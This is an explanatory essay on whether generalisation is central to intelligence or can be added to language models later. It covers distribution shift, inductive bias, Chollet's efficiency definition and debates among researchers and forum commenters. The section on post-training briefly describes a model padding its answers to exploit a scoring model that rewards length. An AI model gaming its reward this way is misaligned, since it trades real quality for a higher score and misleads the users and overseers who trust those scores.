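# Generalisation in language models and humans: is it central to intelligence or can it be added later?

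## What generalisation means and what is in dispute

To generalise is to use what one has learned from some cases to respond correctly to new ones. The word came into machine learning from psychology. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the example of a dog that has learned to sit when its owner says "sit". The dog has generalised if it also sits when a stranger says it, rather than only for the owner's exact sound. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generalise in this sense all the time. Many researchers think they do it less well than people, and there is disagreement about how much that matters.

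Some hold that generalisation matters more than anything else, because intelligence is the ability to cope with new situations. On their view, a system that copes badly lacks the main part of intelligence, however much it knows. The best-known proponents are François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Others hold that a capable system can acquire the ability later. They add that people are less good at generalising than they seem, because most of what people apply to new situations is a rule or concept they learned from somebody else. Nobody seems to have set out this second position in full, but parts of it appear separately in essays and forum comments.

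### How a language model learns

"Later" means after pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output). Fine-tuning changes the weights further using a smaller set of examples, often answers that people have written for this purpose. In reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the model attempts a task several times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, as in mathematics or programming, or from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. With in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt, and its weights don't change.

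The problem of new cases also arises in each of these later stages. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, compares the prompt to a tiny dataset, which can specify a local rule but can also mislead if its examples are unrepresentative. In RL post-training, a scoring model learns from comparisons between answers of one sort. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones compared, and the scores become less reliable. In Zhao's example, if raters preferred detailed answers because the short ones left things out, the scoring model may come to reward length itself, and the language model then pads its answers.

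### Error, gap and shift

Suppose each example pairs an input x with a correct output y, and a probability distribution P describes how often each pair turns up. Call the trained system f. Its expected error on P is its average loss over everything P could produce:

R(f, P) = E[loss(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

The loss is some penalty for a wrong answer, such as the squared distance between prediction and truth. Since nobody has access to the whole of P, practitioners measure the error on the training examples, measure it again on a test set they held back, and subtract:

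generalisation gap = test error − training error

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that, strictly, R(f, P) should replace the test error, which only estimates it. Treating the two as the same can hide the effects of a test set that is noisy, reused or no longer drawn from P.

A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) notes that an untrained network does about equally badly on the training and test sets, so its gap is small while its error can be very large. The gap also does not help much in predicting new abilities. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang (2021) asks how many homes a dishwashing robot must collect training data in before it works in any kitchen, which cannot be determined from the size of the gap.

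The kitchen question is about a distribution other than P. Call it Q. When Q differs from P there is a distribution shift, and Zhao writes the error on Q as

R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ(f, P→Q)

where Δ is the price of the change. The equation is true by definition, so it explains nothing, but it does keep apart two quantities that people often run together. Classical learning theory mostly concerns the gap under P, and a proof that this gap is small puts no limit on Δ.

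In covariate shift, the inputs are new but the rule that connects inputs to outputs stays the same. The rule can also change. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. This example comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which classifies more than 400 papers on generalisation in language processing and calls this kind of change label shift. Zhao calls it concept shift and uses "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is. Arguments about models and people mostly concern covariate shift. If the rule has changed and nothing in the input reveals it, no learner deserves much blame for a wrong answer.

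No method can keep Δ small in every case, as Zhao shows with a short proof. If a region of inputs occurs under Q but never under P, two rules can give opposite answers throughout that region and agree everywhere else. The training data are the same under both rules, so the learner ends up with the same f, and f is wrong somewhere in the region under at least one of them. The argument applies to people as well as machines. A learner that does reliably well in such a region must have an inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit.

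### Five uses of one word

In its weakest sense, generalisation is success on new examples from P, called in-distribution generalisation. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is success on examples from some other distribution, as when a translation system trained on edited prose is given internet posts to translate. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. In Jang's example, a learner that has seen "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" should be able to handle "Bob ran home". Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in another, and far transfer is transfer between tasks that look unlike. As an example of far transfer, Hupkes and colleagues mention an experiment on whether pretraining on music affects how a network later learns language. People also use "generalisation" to mean learning a new task from a few examples, which is usually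 measured by sample efficiency, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

The types of generalisation can overlap. Jang imagines a robot that has learned to "stack many blocks" and to "wash a dish", and is then told to wash many dishes. This could count as a new combination ("many" with "dish") or as a longer version of a familiar task, and he doubts that it matters which.

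Success in one of these senses is poor evidence of success in another. Hupkes and colleagues report that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. But in one common kind of test, where a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, researchers found that models could make correct predictions from the second sentence alone. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples had left clues in their wording and grammar. For instance, a second sentence containing a negation was more likely to contradict the first. These models did well on fresh examples from the same source and badly on other datasets for the same task, so their results could be cited as evidence of either good or bad generalisation.

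### A straight line outside its interval

A small calculation illustrates the phrase "out of distribution". Suppose the true rule is y = x², P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner can fit only straight lines. The line with the least mean squared error is y = x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, or about 0.0056. It's a decent fit on that interval, never more than 1/6 away from the curve. At x = 3, outside the interval, the line gives 2.83, while the true value is 9.

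The error gets there gradually, as one can see by sliding the interval to the right and keeping the same line:

| Inputs spread evenly over | Mean squared error | Multiple of the error on 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0056 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.0090 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.151 | 27 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.339 | 241 |

For the interval from 1 to 2, Δ in the earlier formula is exactly 4/3. If "out of distribution" means only that Q differs from P, then the intervals from 0.1 to 1.1 and from 1 to 2 are equally out of distribution, but someone using the line on 0.1 to 1.1 would hardly notice the shift.

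More data from the interval would not fix the failure at x = 3, because even with a million points the learner would still end up with the same line. A learner that considered parabolas would find the curve from three exact points and answer 9. But it would also answer 9, wrongly, if the true rule followed x² up to 1 and then went flat.

### In and out as matters of degree

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 describes generalisation in language models as a continuous spectrum of how far a learner can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. On this view, the meaning of "out of distribution" depends on the context. How far humans generalise also varies by domain. They cope extremely well with changes in their physical surroundings, while novel mathematics is considered a pinnacle of intelligence. The blogger attributes these differences to how long evolution spent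 optimising for each environment.

The straight line supports this up to a point. It has only one input, so "how far" has an obvious meaning, which it lacks for text. Even for length, probably the easiest axis to think of, Jang notes that one could count the words going in, the words coming out, or the depth of nesting in a sentence. Psychologists met the same difficulty earlier. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that the tendency to respond to two things alike falls off exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2025), a review of the psychological theories, also reports the standing objection that similarity is too flexible, because it can be defined in endless ways for any pair of things. So the spectrum is a better picture than the two boxes, but nobody can measure a position on it without first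 defining distance.

Coverage is how much of the range of possible test cases the training data contain. Where researchers can specify it, performance need not decline smoothly outside the training data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports experiments with transformers, the type of network behind language models, that learned to infer linear functions from examples in the prompt. Each function corresponds to a direction in space, and the training functions covered only a cap of directions around a pole. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees from the pole, where 180 would include every direction, the networks did well on all directions, including those outside the cap. The result is clear, but the setting is very simple, and it's hard to know how much carries over to text.

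For a model trained on much of the internet, nobody can specify the equivalent of the interval from 0 to 1. Developers often don't release the training data. The data is also so broad and uncontrolled that, as Zhao points out, a model can look robust merely because a test resembles something in it. Hupkes and colleagues needed a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. Sometimes there are signs that test data leaked into training. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks that came out before its release and much worse on later ones.

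One way round this is to use a small, controlled setting. The experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) start with a model trained only on simple machine-written stories, which contain essentially no typing errors. The researchers then add errors to a chosen percentage of the words, so the size of the shift is known. Whether an input is out of distribution depends as much on the model's training as on the input. The same misspellings are familiar to a commercial chatbot, which routinely answers misspelt questions.

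### What cognitive scientists mean by it

Researchers in AI and in cognitive science have often used "generalisation" to mean different things. According to Ilievski and colleagues, cognitive scientists commonly mean abstraction and concept learning, or how a person gets from particular cases to a general idea. In machine learning, the usual concern is how well a finished model predicts data it has not seen. Ilievski and colleagues sort the uses into a process (arriving at general rules and concepts), a product (the rule or concept itself) and an operator (the product applied to new data). The formulas above capture only the operator, because R(f, Q) contains no information about how f was produced or whether f includes anything one would call a concept.

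The split between the disciplines isn't absolute. Wu and colleagues, writing for psychologists, define generalisation as applying acquired knowledge to new, unfamiliar situations, which is close to the operator. Still, when people talk past each other, this split is often the reason. If one person sees a high score on unfamiliar problems and says that the model generalises, and another replies that it has no real concepts, the first is talking about the operator and the second about the product.

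Ilievski and colleagues think that people generalise well from little data because they have strong common-sense expectations, which come from evolution, experience or both. These expectations are the inductive bias discussed in the impossibility proof. They also hold that statistical methods, including neural networks, can be expected to generalise only in areas that the observations cover. That claim looks too strong. In their summary table, they rate each family of methods with only a plus or a minus, and they give statistical methods a minus both for coping with shifted data and for learning from a few samples. Yet they write in the text that language models have "remarkable capabilities" for learning from a few examples. Pluses and minuses can't show differences of degree, and the evidence of the straight line and the cap of directions suggests that generalisation should be treated as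 a matter of degree.

### Borrowed and created generalisations

Ilievski and colleagues add that the process of generalisation can start from an existing model as well as from examples, which is relevant to human learning. The learner extends that model or carries it over to situations outside its original scope.

A borrowed generalisation is a rule or concept that the learner took from other people or their texts. A created generalisation is one that the learner formed from cases without anyone supplying it. Suppose a teacher tells one pupil that the output is the square of the input, and another pupil works this out from a handful of points. Both answer 9 for x = 3, a case neither has seen before, so both have generalised, the first with a borrowed rule and the second with one she created. Even with a borrowed rule, the learner has to recognise that it covers the new case and work out what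 it implies there, and can get either wrong.

A test that scores only answers can't show whether a learner created a rule or took it from others. Language models learn from text containing a vast number of rules that people wrote down, so a correct answer to a new problem is usually compatible with either origin. The same is true of a university graduate's answers. Creation is also relative to the learner. A child who works out for herself that the order of adding doesn't matter has created that generalisation, though others had it long before her. So has a network that recovers a rule from worked cases when its training data never state the rule. In many real cases, the learner will have put a rule together alone but used borrowed concepts to do so.

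Wu and colleagues explain that rules transfer quickly to new cases and combine with one another, but are hard to learn because there are infinitely many candidates. A learner can avoid searching through them by borrowing a rule from somebody else. It seems to follow that a learner who is good at applying rules but bad at finding them could look very capable where people have already written the rules down, and much less capable elsewhere.

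### Three claims

The dispute involves three separate claims. One is that generalisation is central to intelligence. If this is more than a definition of "intelligence", it must mean that weak generalisation limits a system in ways that wide knowledge and broad coverage can't make up for.

Another claim is that generalisation can be added later to a system that is already capable. Evidence for this would have to show that fine-tuning, RL post-training, extra computation or some other addition improves performance on cases far from anything in the training data, and doesn't just widen the range of cases that training covers. A person could accept this and also think generalisation is central to intelligence, since an essential ability can still be added late.

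The remaining claim is that people learn most of their generalisations from other people. Only research on how people learn, alone and from one another, can support it. If it is true, it lowers the human standard for creating rules, but not for applying rules to new cases.

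## The argument that generalisation is central to intelligence

The argument that generalisation is central to intelligence starts from the logical point that no learner can get to a new case from its data alone. Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this point. Research on animals also indicates that at least one kind of generalisation is very old, and Sutskever and others argue that today's language models lack a kind that people have. One can accept the logic and the biology and still reject the conclusion about language models.

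### No learning without a bias

Zhao's proof concerned a region of inputs that training never reaches, but the same reasoning applies to a single unseen case. In a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner that judges rules only by whether they fit its examples can only repeat what it has seen, because the rules that fit lead to different answers for every new case.

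Suppose three switches control a lamp. They have eight settings, and the learner has seen six of them. Each time, the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was on. The settings it hasn't seen are on-on-off and on-on-on, and four rules fit everything so far:

| Lamp at on-on-off | Lamp at on-on-on | Correct answers if the learner guesses "on" for both | Correct answers if it guesses "off" for both |
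|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 2 |
| off | on | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 2 | 0 |

Most people would guess "on" for both. Averaged across the four rules, that guess gets half the answers right, and so does the counterintuitive guess of "off" for both.

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a general version, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, state that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof for any number of labels in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every way of assigning k labels to the inputs is equally likely, each label has probability 1/k for an unseen input, whatever the training labels were. The expected error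 is therefore (k − 1)/k for every learner, the same as for random guessing.

Lattimore and Hutter object to the assumption that all problems are equally likely. On that assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They prefer to give more weight to simple rules and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Goldblum and colleagues cite a bound showing that very few strings are simple in this sense, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, whereas real datasets compress well.

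Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured number sequences that short expressions can generate. Larger versions did so more strongly, and even untrained language models favoured such sequences.

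The theorem establishes that every learner needs a bias, but not that the bias must be rich, specialised or particularly human, and neural networks already have a useful one. A pretrained model that does better than a lookup table already generalises to some extent, so "adding generalisation later" can only mean extending or redirecting that ability through further training.

A preference for simplicity isn't always enough, though. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen four-bit inputs, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight inputs that begin with 0, every label it sees is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0". That rule is wrong on the other eight inputs. If the inputs had been chosen by coin flips, the simplest rule that fit would very probably have been correct. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish the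 theorem from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. Their results help explain how one kind of learner can succeed at many problems, but they don't cover what happens when training misses an important part of a problem.

### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence under this definition. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's puzzle tests, argues that developers can use unlimited priors or training data to give a system skill, and that this masks the system's own ability to generalise.

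The definition has three main components besides skill. Priors are the information about a task that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training situations do not determine.

Chollet measures them all by program length. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to the required level, and T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length still needed once T is available. Then

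generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

priors = (H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S)

To get experience, Chollet adds up how much each new piece of data shortens what the system still lacks of S, and divides the total by H(S). For one task and one course of training, the score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He then averages over courses of training and over tasks, with weights for how much each task matters.

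In the sixteen-input example, if training includes only inputs that begin with 0, then T is "always 0". T lacks most of S, so generalisation difficulty is high. If a coin flip decides which inputs are used for training, T is probably the same program as S. In that case the difficulty is zero and so is the score, even for a learner that gets every answer right. Under this definition, a system gets no credit for success that its training data already covered.

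Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has none, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation is in-distribution, as when an image classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. A system with broad generalisation handles a whole category of tasks, including situations its designers didn't foresee. A household robot that could work in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

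System-centric generalisation means handling situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that are new to its developer as well. If an engineer foresees snow and writes a rule for driving on it, a car that copes with its first snowfall has generalised only in the system-centric sense. The developer-aware version of the formula therefore treats the initial system as available along with T, so anything the developer built in lowers the difficulty.

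An obvious objection is that Chollet has stipulated what "intelligence" means, and he doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker sensibly doubts that the broad everyday notion comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but agrees that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. People also call someone intelligent for what she can do now, however long it took her to learn.

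In practice, nobody can work out the score for a real system, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a usable substitute, and models have improved greatly on them since 2019. The definition also can't settle whether a slow learner with vast experience will be less capable than a fast learner with little. It usefully separates efficiency from skill, but someone who cares mainly about what AI systems can do may reasonably care more about skill.

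### How old is generalisation?

Chollet argues that human efficiency depends partly on a small stock of innate "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and space, most of which people share with other species. Generalisation is also widespread among animals. In a 1956 experiment, the psychologists Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck at a key that glowed in one colour, and then changed the colour. The birds still pecked, but less often the further the new wavelength was from the original. Psychologists call this decline a generalisation gradient. Shepard's law of exponential decline describes these gradients, and Shepard suggested that it might hold for all sentient organisms.

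Wu and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the law. Suppose an animal finds that a berry is good to eat. Some region of similar things will have the same consequence, but the animal doesn't know how far the region extends. A very similar berry probably lies inside it, and a very different one probably doesn't. In one dimension, if the region has length s and could lie anywhere around the first berry, the chance that it also contains a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Averaging over the possible lengths gives

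g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) p(s) ds, for s from d upwards

where p(s) is the probability of each length. If p(s) = s·e^(−s), the result is exactly e^(−d), so the tendency to respond falls to 37% at distance 1 and 14% at distance 2. Shepard found that many other assumptions about the lengths lead to nearly the same curve.

This counts against the idea that generalisation was a late refinement in minds that had previously only memorised. No two experiences are identical, so a pigeon that responded only to the exact shade it had seen would hardly ever respond.

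It's much less clear that the point extends to abstract reasoning. Wu and colleagues distinguish generalising by similarity from generalising by explicit rules, and a gradient is evidence of generalising by similarity. They also describe neural networks as a common way to model similarity-based learning. So networks already have, in some form, the ability that has been shown to be ancient.

However, the two kinds are mathematically linked. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed a theory of concept learning in which the hypotheses can be rules as well as regions. Suppose someone draws the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 at random from a secret set of numbers up to 100. The set might be the 50 even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. Each draw is 50/6 times as likely under the smaller set, so after four draws the evidence favours powers of two by a factor of about 4,800.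 The learner reaches an abstract rule by much the same reasoning that produces the gradient. But the learner must already have "power of two" among its candidates, and experiments with pigeons do not help explain where such a candidate comes from.

Engineers also don't have to follow evolution's order. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, cites Moravec's paradox, the rule of thumb that skills which evolved long ago are the hardest to reverse-engineer because people use them without conscious thought. That would make generalisation difficult to add late, but not impossible.

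### What current models are said to lack

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that did well on hard tests made strange mistakes in use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the programmer complains. Sutskever suspected that companies design RL training tasks with published tests in mind, which would mean, in Chollet's terms, that the tests are no longer new to the developer. If models also generalise poorly, such training would raise their test scores but improve their other work much less.

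Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like an extreme version of the first. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some students simply have "it". This doesn't explain the difference between the students, and any such student already has many years of other learning.

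Sutskever's more substantial argument starts from the possibility that people learn quickly because evolution prepared them to. He finds this plausible for vision, hearing and movement. He thinks that at five, having seen little of the world, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that if people still learn them reliably from few examples, their advantage is probably not a complicated inherited prior, and they may just have a better way of learning.

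The inference is reasonable but not secure. The core knowledge Chollet describes includes number and space, so evolution may have supplied some of the foundations of mathematics. People also learn mathematics through notation and teaching that earlier generations refined. And shash42 observed that new mathematics is one of the areas where human generalisation looks least impressive. Sutskever himself suggested that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case the difference might be partly one of computing power. He believes researchers can build systems that learn as people do, since people are proof that it's possible, but he doesn't expect a hundred times more of the same training to produce them.

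Armstrong gave a related diagnosis in 2026. He uses "strong generalisation" for the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in novel situations without losing track of what is going on. It involves noticing that a situation doesn't fit, selecting the relevant concepts, and reasoning with them to a conclusion. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the reasoning but unreliable when given a description that uses the wrong concepts.

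Armstrong tested this with an old story, in which Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, which never mentions a chicken, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener, A, grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and argues that B isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, replies that B fits the description. Armstrong asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 who was right, and it sided with C. It recognised the resemblance to the Diogenes story and remarked that A should have looked for a plucked bird, but it never considered that B might be one.

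The example shows what Armstrong means, but it's weak evidence. He tried one prompt on one model and reported no answers from people. He admits that "fellow" suggests a human and says he meant to mislead the model. Many people would probably have given the same answer as Claude.

Jeremy Howard, whose work in 2018 helped to establish the modern approach to training language models, drew on more everyday experience on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in March 2026. He said that a model typed about 90% of his new code by then, but that this hadn't made him much more productive. In his research he saw models go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" several times a day, which he attributed to their leaving the training distribution. He compared this to a fitted curve, which can veer wildly beyond the data.

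Howard's best example is a C compiler that Claude wrote in the programming language Rust. Anthropic had presented it as a clean-room implementation, meaning that Claude had no access to existing compiler code while writing it. But Claude's training data contained a great deal of such code. According to Howard, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler, recognised in Claude's compiler a design decision that he had made and now considers a mistake. No other compiler had it. This is good evidence that Claude borrowed the decision, though borrowing may not explain everything impressive that models do.

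Howard's claim is hard to test because he allows that models can combine existing ideas in a vast number of ways. If anything a model could assemble from existing texts counts as inside the distribution, it's hard to say what falls outside it. Calling a failure out-of-distribution afterwards explains little unless someone could have predicted it. One programmer who responded to Howard's remarks had a different explanation, that models usually fail because they don't have enough information about the task, and reported remarkable results after writing out the relevant background in detail. Armstrong has acknowledged that the wider debate is also hard to settle. Models keep improving at particular skills, and new failures keep appearing after each improvement, so both sides can see strong confirmation of their views.

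### Whether broad coverage could be enough

Even if all these diagnoses are right, a system with enough coverage might not need to generalise very far. It would still need to generalise, because its examples are unlikely to include every situation. If a situation has 30 independent yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible situations, and a million examples cover less than 0.1% of them. Each further feature halves that share. But generalising from each example to similar cases might be enough, provided the examples are dense where people need answers. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real data has a great deal of simple structure makes this more plausible than the number of possible situations suggests.

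Howard partly agrees, saying that for a great many tasks it makes no difference whether a system is intelligent or only pretending, as long as it stays in the region where the pretence works. Someone who writes routine software may seldom leave that region, but Howard says his own work takes him outside it every day.

Armstrong believes that AI could become very powerful even without strong generalisation, because a system can test its model of the world against reality and correct it. With unlimited data and computing power, it could in principle discover every empirical fact this way. Strong generalisation would greatly reduce the data and computing power needed, but he doesn't consider it fundamentally necessary.

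He doesn't think the same is true of alignment, by which he means getting an AI to act on human values. No experiment can show that a system has extended a value wrongly to a situation nobody has met before. If the concept "human" stops being useful for prediction, a system can drop it from its model of the world, but nobody wants it to drop humans from its values. Armstrong concludes that an AI can't be aligned unless it can generalise values at least as well as people do. He is working on a method for this and hopes to sell systems that use it, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion. His concession about power counts against the view that generalisation is the main part of intelligence, if intelligence is judged by what a system can accomplish. But it doesn't conflict with Chollet's definition, since a system that needed unlimited data would learn extremely inefficiently.

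## The argument that generalisation can be added later

Someone can accept that language models generalise worse than people and still expect the weakness to disappear or to matter less over time. This section reconstructs the argument for that view, mostly from forum comments and blog posts. Some of the people whose points are used here would reject other parts of the argument.

The most complete list of the argument's parts comes from an opponent, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that language models can form concepts as people do. In an exchange in *All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies*, he described the answers he hears to this doubt. Some people set concepts aside and point to rising benchmark scores. Some think that training already lets models acquire whatever concepts they need. Others expect future research to supply what is missing, for example with something like curiosity during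 reinforcement learning. Still others believe that combining existing concepts is enough for AI systems to start rapidly improving themselves.

### Two formulas for general intelligence

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI safety write, contrasted two formulas:

general intelligence = general learning algorithm + data

general intelligence = learning algorithm + general data

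People can handle many domains because of how they learn, on the general-algorithm view, or because they learn from an enormous stock of methods and concepts that others have built up, on the general-data view, which owes much to anthropologist Joseph Henrich. The commenter called the contrast fuzzy and didn't fully endorse it, but increasingly suspected that the data matters more.

Both sides use space travel as an example. *General intelligence* says humans can figure out how to launch interplanetary probes "just by staring at the environment for a while". Similarly, in *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet thinks a neural network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can use physics to get there in one or a few. The commenter draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the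 United States had to put former Nazi engineers in charge because they had experience with rockets, and that the people who walked on the moon didn't get their training data from the savannah.

The rocket engineers had learned their mechanics from other people, so they were applying a generalisation that others had created. The moon landing is therefore good evidence that people working over centuries can produce generalisations with a very long reach, but much weaker evidence about what one person can do alone.

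The general-algorithm and general-data views aren't really alternatives. A dog in a professor's house hears much of the same talk as the professor's children but doesn't learn to speak, so the general-data view can't mean that any algorithm is enough. The practical question is whether today's models would gain more from a better algorithm or from broader data. Either could be added later, so someone who holds the general-algorithm view can still accept that generalisation can be too.

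### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most useful tasks need only concepts that people already have.
2. People also do badly outside the domains they know.
3. Later work can supply what language models lack.
4. So weak generalisation today doesn't show that the present approach will fail.

The conclusion is modest, since an approach can fail even if nobody can yet show that it will. It rests on two separate ideas. The first is that known concepts are enough for most tasks, in which case a model may be very useful without generalising much better than it does now. The second is that later work can supply the ability to generalise, which would make the number of tasks that need it irrelevant.

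**Known concepts.** Another LessWrong commenter used to think that a poor ability to learn new concepts from few examples was a big obstacle for language models, but changed their mind. They wrote that powerful new concepts are rarely invented and spread slowly through society. Books already describe existing concepts in detail, so a system that used them skilfully could far surpass people in strategy and even improve itself. The commenter added that people probably need weeks or months to absorb a new framework, and that an AI that learned new concepts poorly could compensate by trying them out in simulations, checking the results against reality and retraining itself on the concepts that held up.

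Benson-Tilsen replied that he doesn't think the models are skilled users of existing concepts. The reasoning also has a gap, because something rare can still matter a great deal. People also form small new concepts all the time. An accountant who joins a firm has to learn what a particular client means by "urgent" and which old spreadsheets nobody trusts, and no book covers that. The premise is most plausible for standardised work and least plausible for research.

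People can struggle to apply even simple rules. Hardly anyone could play noughts and crosses in seven dimensions in their head. In the Wason card task, four cards show 7, E, 4 and G, and the rule to test is that any card with an odd number has a vowel on the other side. The cards to turn over are 7 and G, since only an odd number paired with a consonant would break the rule. Many people choose E, which can't break it. The commenter who brought up this task cautioned that psychologists were looking for problems that would catch people out, and seldom paid participants enough to make them think hard.

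Some apparent failures of generalisation come from unfair tests. In one experiment, researchers trained simple video models on artificial scenes and found that the models were more likely to predict a change in an object's shape than in its velocity. A participant in the LessWrong debate compared this to telling someone half the rules of an invented game and asking about the other half. People know that objects often change velocity and seldom change shape, but the training scenes didn't show this. Still, all these examples show only that people's ability to generalise is limited too, not that it is as limited as the models'.

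A person improves much more over a thousand games of chess or go than a game-playing AI does. One forum user took this as a sign that AIs lack some way of learning. Later work might still supply it. Another user answered that researchers had hardly tried to make these systems learn from little data, because an AI can easily play more games against itself. The systems are also small. By this user's very rough figures, game-playing networks are about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains, so the game networks are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain. Larger networks learn more from each example, so small ones would learn slowly even if their algorithm were as good as the brain's.

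This is a reasonable explanation for the games, but size can't explain as much of the difference for large language models. In *LLM Catapult*, the essayist Gwern still considers it an anomaly without a good answer that they need orders of magnitude more data than people do. Training also won't necessarily produce an ability just because it would be useful. One forum user pointed out that if usefulness were enough, animals should have evolved telepathy, since it would help them in social situations.

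*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that developers can't make up for inefficient learning with ever more data and computing power. It calls this physically impossible, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the electricity that much larger reinforcement learning runs would consume. This objection applies to scaling up the same kind of training. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought proposes a different route, in which AI systems first become superhuman at AI research and then invent a learning algorithm that needs far less data.

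This proposal could fail because AI research may itself require the generalisation that language models lack. In a LessWrong discussion, one person expected language models to automate the search for better algorithms and find something dramatically better than the transformer. Another thought language models were inherently bad at searching in a new domain, in which case the automated search might never start.

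### Four meanings of "later"

"Added later" can mean added later in a single training run, in a later training stage, at the time of use, or by a wider system of tools, people and institutions around the model, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| When the ability arrives | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Later in one training run | Errors on unfamiliar cases start to fall late in training, with no new kinds of data | Those errors level off while errors on familiar cases keep falling |
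| In a later training stage | Training on some tasks improves performance on tasks unlike them | Improvements stop at the trained tasks and their close relatives |
| At the time of use | With more computation or a few examples, the same weights solve new kinds of problem | The extra help works only on familiar kinds of problem |
| In a wider system | The whole system copes with new cases while people do less and less of the work | People go on supplying whatever is new in each case |

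For the first three, researchers also need to know what the model has already seen, or they may only be measuring coverage.

When a model is part of a wider system, it is hard to tell how much of the credit for a result belongs to the model. One commenter observed that current models can solve novel problems if the user lays the groundwork and asks the right question, which may be most of the work. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that getting new ideas from models may be an engineering problem. Programmers have built a lot of scaffolding (software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, context and repeated attempts) for writing code, but far less for finding ideas. If scaffolding for finding ideas worked, a company might not care that the model couldn't have found them alone, since people also rely on notebooks and colleagues.

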